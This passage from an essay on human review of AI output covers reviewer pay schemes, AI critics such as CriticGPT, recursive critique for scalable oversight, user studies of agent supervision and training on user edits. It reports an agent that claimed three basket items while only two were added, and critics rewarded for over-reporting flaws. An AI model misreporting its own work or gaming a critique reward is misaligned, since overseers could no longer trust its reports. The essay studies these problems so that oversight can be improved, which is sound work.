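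Together, these three obstacles made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than simple explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others. The obstacles may therefore help least with the reviewers who most need help. They also take time, and busy reviewers will probably turn them off if a company makes them optional.

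A first judgement is better proof of work when it is hard to guess. Suppose an AI system recommends approving 95% of loan applications. Someone who types "approve" every time without opening a file will agree with it 95% of the time. A reviewer who enters a company's quarterly revenue before seeing the AI's figure, and gets it right to the last digit, has almost certainly opened the accounts. A reviewer cannot write a whole brief before reading the AI's draft, but could look up three important figures first. If they matched the draft, the company would have a record of verification even though the reviewer had made no edits.

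Reviewers would probably find that the figures they looked up were right, which might make them relax about the rest. Choosing the three figures at random would reduce this problem, since nobody could learn which parts of a draft to skip. Reviewers should check clearly important figures, such as drug doses, every time.

### The missing experiment on pay

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that paid some reviewers for edits and others for errors caught. The airports that reward high catch rates are similar to the second group, but Buser and colleagues did not compare them with airports that pay a flat wage. The factory experiment by Hong and colleagues rewarded quantity, but its workers made things rather than checking them.

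The fair test outlined in the opening section would need at least four groups. One would earn a flat fee, one a payment per edit, one a payment per error caught, and one a payment per error caught minus a deduction for each correct statement made wrong. The average payment should be the same in each group, so that any differences in results come from what people are paid for. Comparing the last two groups would show whether paying people to catch errors makes them better at telling errors from correct statements or only more inclined to suspect errors.

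A moderately sized experiment would be enough. Suppose each reviewer sees 20 planted errors, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%. If reviewers were about equally good, each group would need about 350 planted errors. But some people are better reviewers than others, so each person's results are correlated. With a modest correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 1,000 planted errors, or roughly 50 reviewers, which is far more than Biro's study of doctors had.

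### AI systems that criticise AI output

All these methods assume that a competent person can tell whether an answer is right by checking it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about answers that people cannot easily judge, such as a summary of a long book or thousands of lines of code. One proposal is to have an AI system write a critique that points the reviewer to possible mistakes.

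In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. People found about 50% more flaws when they had the critiques, including in summaries that other people had written to be misleading. The researchers also found signs that models could sometimes identify a bad answer but not explain what was wrong with it, so when a model reports no flaws, that is weak evidence that a text is sound.

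OpenAI's CriticGPT applied the idea to computer code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them, and the researchers used these bugs to train and test the critic. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but they also reported problems that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Both systems are far behind current models, so these results are better evidence for the method than for what critics can do now.

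Like a translator paid by the edit, an AI critic trained only to report problems scores better by reporting more, whether or not the complaints are sound. McAleese and colleagues therefore had to balance thoroughness against false complaints. Human reviewers whose employer counts edits could also exploit a critic by accepting every suggestion unread, earning credit for bad suggestions as well as good ones.

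Later work addresses cases where people cannot judge the critique either. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) explores whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and whether judging a critique of that critique is easier still. The results were encouraging, but a long chain of critiques is useful only if the person at the end can recognise a good argument about a subject they do not understand.

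### People who supervise agents

An AI agent's work is harder to review than a finished text because the agent carries out a task in several steps, and a small early mistake can spoil everything after it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that operates a web browser and shows its actions as it works.

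In the first of three small studies, 12 people who were familiar with agents gave the agent the same tasks. When they used it to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, they got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, ordering a pizza, one participant believed the agent's report that it had put three items in the basket, although the browser showed only two. The order ended up including garlic puffs and fries. As in Skitka's cockpit experiments with students, the evidence of the error was on the screen.

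The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps and the most with a list of what the task required. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A plausible account of the steps seems to have reassured them without helping them check whether the agent had done each one correctly.

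The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, a moderate gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. Still, an employer that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the new design a success.

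### What reviewers believe about the AI

How much a reviewer checks also depends on what they have heard about the AI's accuracy. Lijo tested this by giving an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, short briefs that each contained nine figures from three companies' accounts. Each brief had either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures would take 27 minutes, which is 4.5% of 10 hours and gives the threshold mentioned earlier.

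In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 briefs contained an error. Lijo sometimes told the reviewer the true rate and sometimes told it the rate was 3%.

| What Lijo told the reviewer | Reviews with no lookups | Briefs with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% are wrong | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| 3% are wrong | 29 of 40 | 22.5% |
| 3% are wrong, but treat that claim as unverified | 26 or more of 40 | 17.5% |

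With the false figure, the reviewer checked about seven fewer of the nine figures and let through nine of the 12 errors. Each brief took about 21 minutes less to check but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work. Across all three groups, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, and missed the other errors because it did not look up those lines.

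The warning hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Its instructions included the costs, which favoured not checking at a 3% error rate, so it was behaving sensibly given false information. Lijo notes that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people, who would not usually work out the costs so exactly. But a company that repeats a supplier's optimistic accuracy figure to its reviewers is taking an avoidable risk, because it could measure accuracy itself through random rechecking.

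Planting errors could counter the effect. If the AI is wrong in 3% of briefs and the company plants an error in another 3%, a reviewer who knows this would expect errors in 6% of briefs. At Lijo's costs, a full check would then be worthwhile, provided that missing a planted error had the same consequences for the reviewer as missing a real one.

### When edits become training data

Edits can affect future drafts as well as the reviewer's pay, because developers can train AI systems on them. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example. An AI system writes a summary or an email, and the user edits it. A language model then compares the two versions and writes a description of what the user seems to prefer. The system adds that description to its instructions for the next similar task. The goal is to reduce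 the total edit distance over time.

Gao and colleagues tested this with simulated users who had fixed preferences, such as short sentences and playful language in summaries for young children. The method reduced editing, and it is a sensible way to learn a person's style. But if the user changes little or nothing, the system treats its current description as correct, whether the user checked and approved the text or never read it.

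*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues) compares three ways to train a system on the same user edits: training it to copy the final text, to prefer the final text to the draft, or to produce drafts that need fewer edits. The table shows what each method would teach the system about a figure in a report.

| What the reviewer does | Copy the final text | Prefer the final text to the draft | Reduce edits |
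|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a wrong figure | Teaches the right figure | Favours the right figure | Small penalty for the draft |
| Rewords three correct sentences | Teaches the new wording | Favours the new wording | Larger penalty for the draft |
| Approves a wrong figure unread | Teaches the wrong figure | Teaches nothing about it | No penalty |
| Checks a right figure and leaves it | Teaches the right figure | Teaches nothing about it | No penalty |

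Training a system to reduce edits treats the last two reviewers identically, and penalizes the system more for three correct sentences that a reviewer rewords than for one wrong figure. If an employer also pays for edits, reviewers will make many cosmetic ones, and the system will learn to write in the style they prefer. Its drafts will then need fewer edits but won't necessarily contain fewer errors.

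Developers could reduce the problem by asking reviewers to mark each edit as a correction or a matter of style, and to record which statements they checked. A reviewer's confirmation that a figure was right would then be useful training data even though the text had not changed. Reviewers might confirm statements without checking them, so developers would still need planted errors or random rechecks to decide whose confirmations to trust. Before training on the finished texts, developers would also have to remove any planted errors that reviewers missed, or the system would learn them as approved facts.
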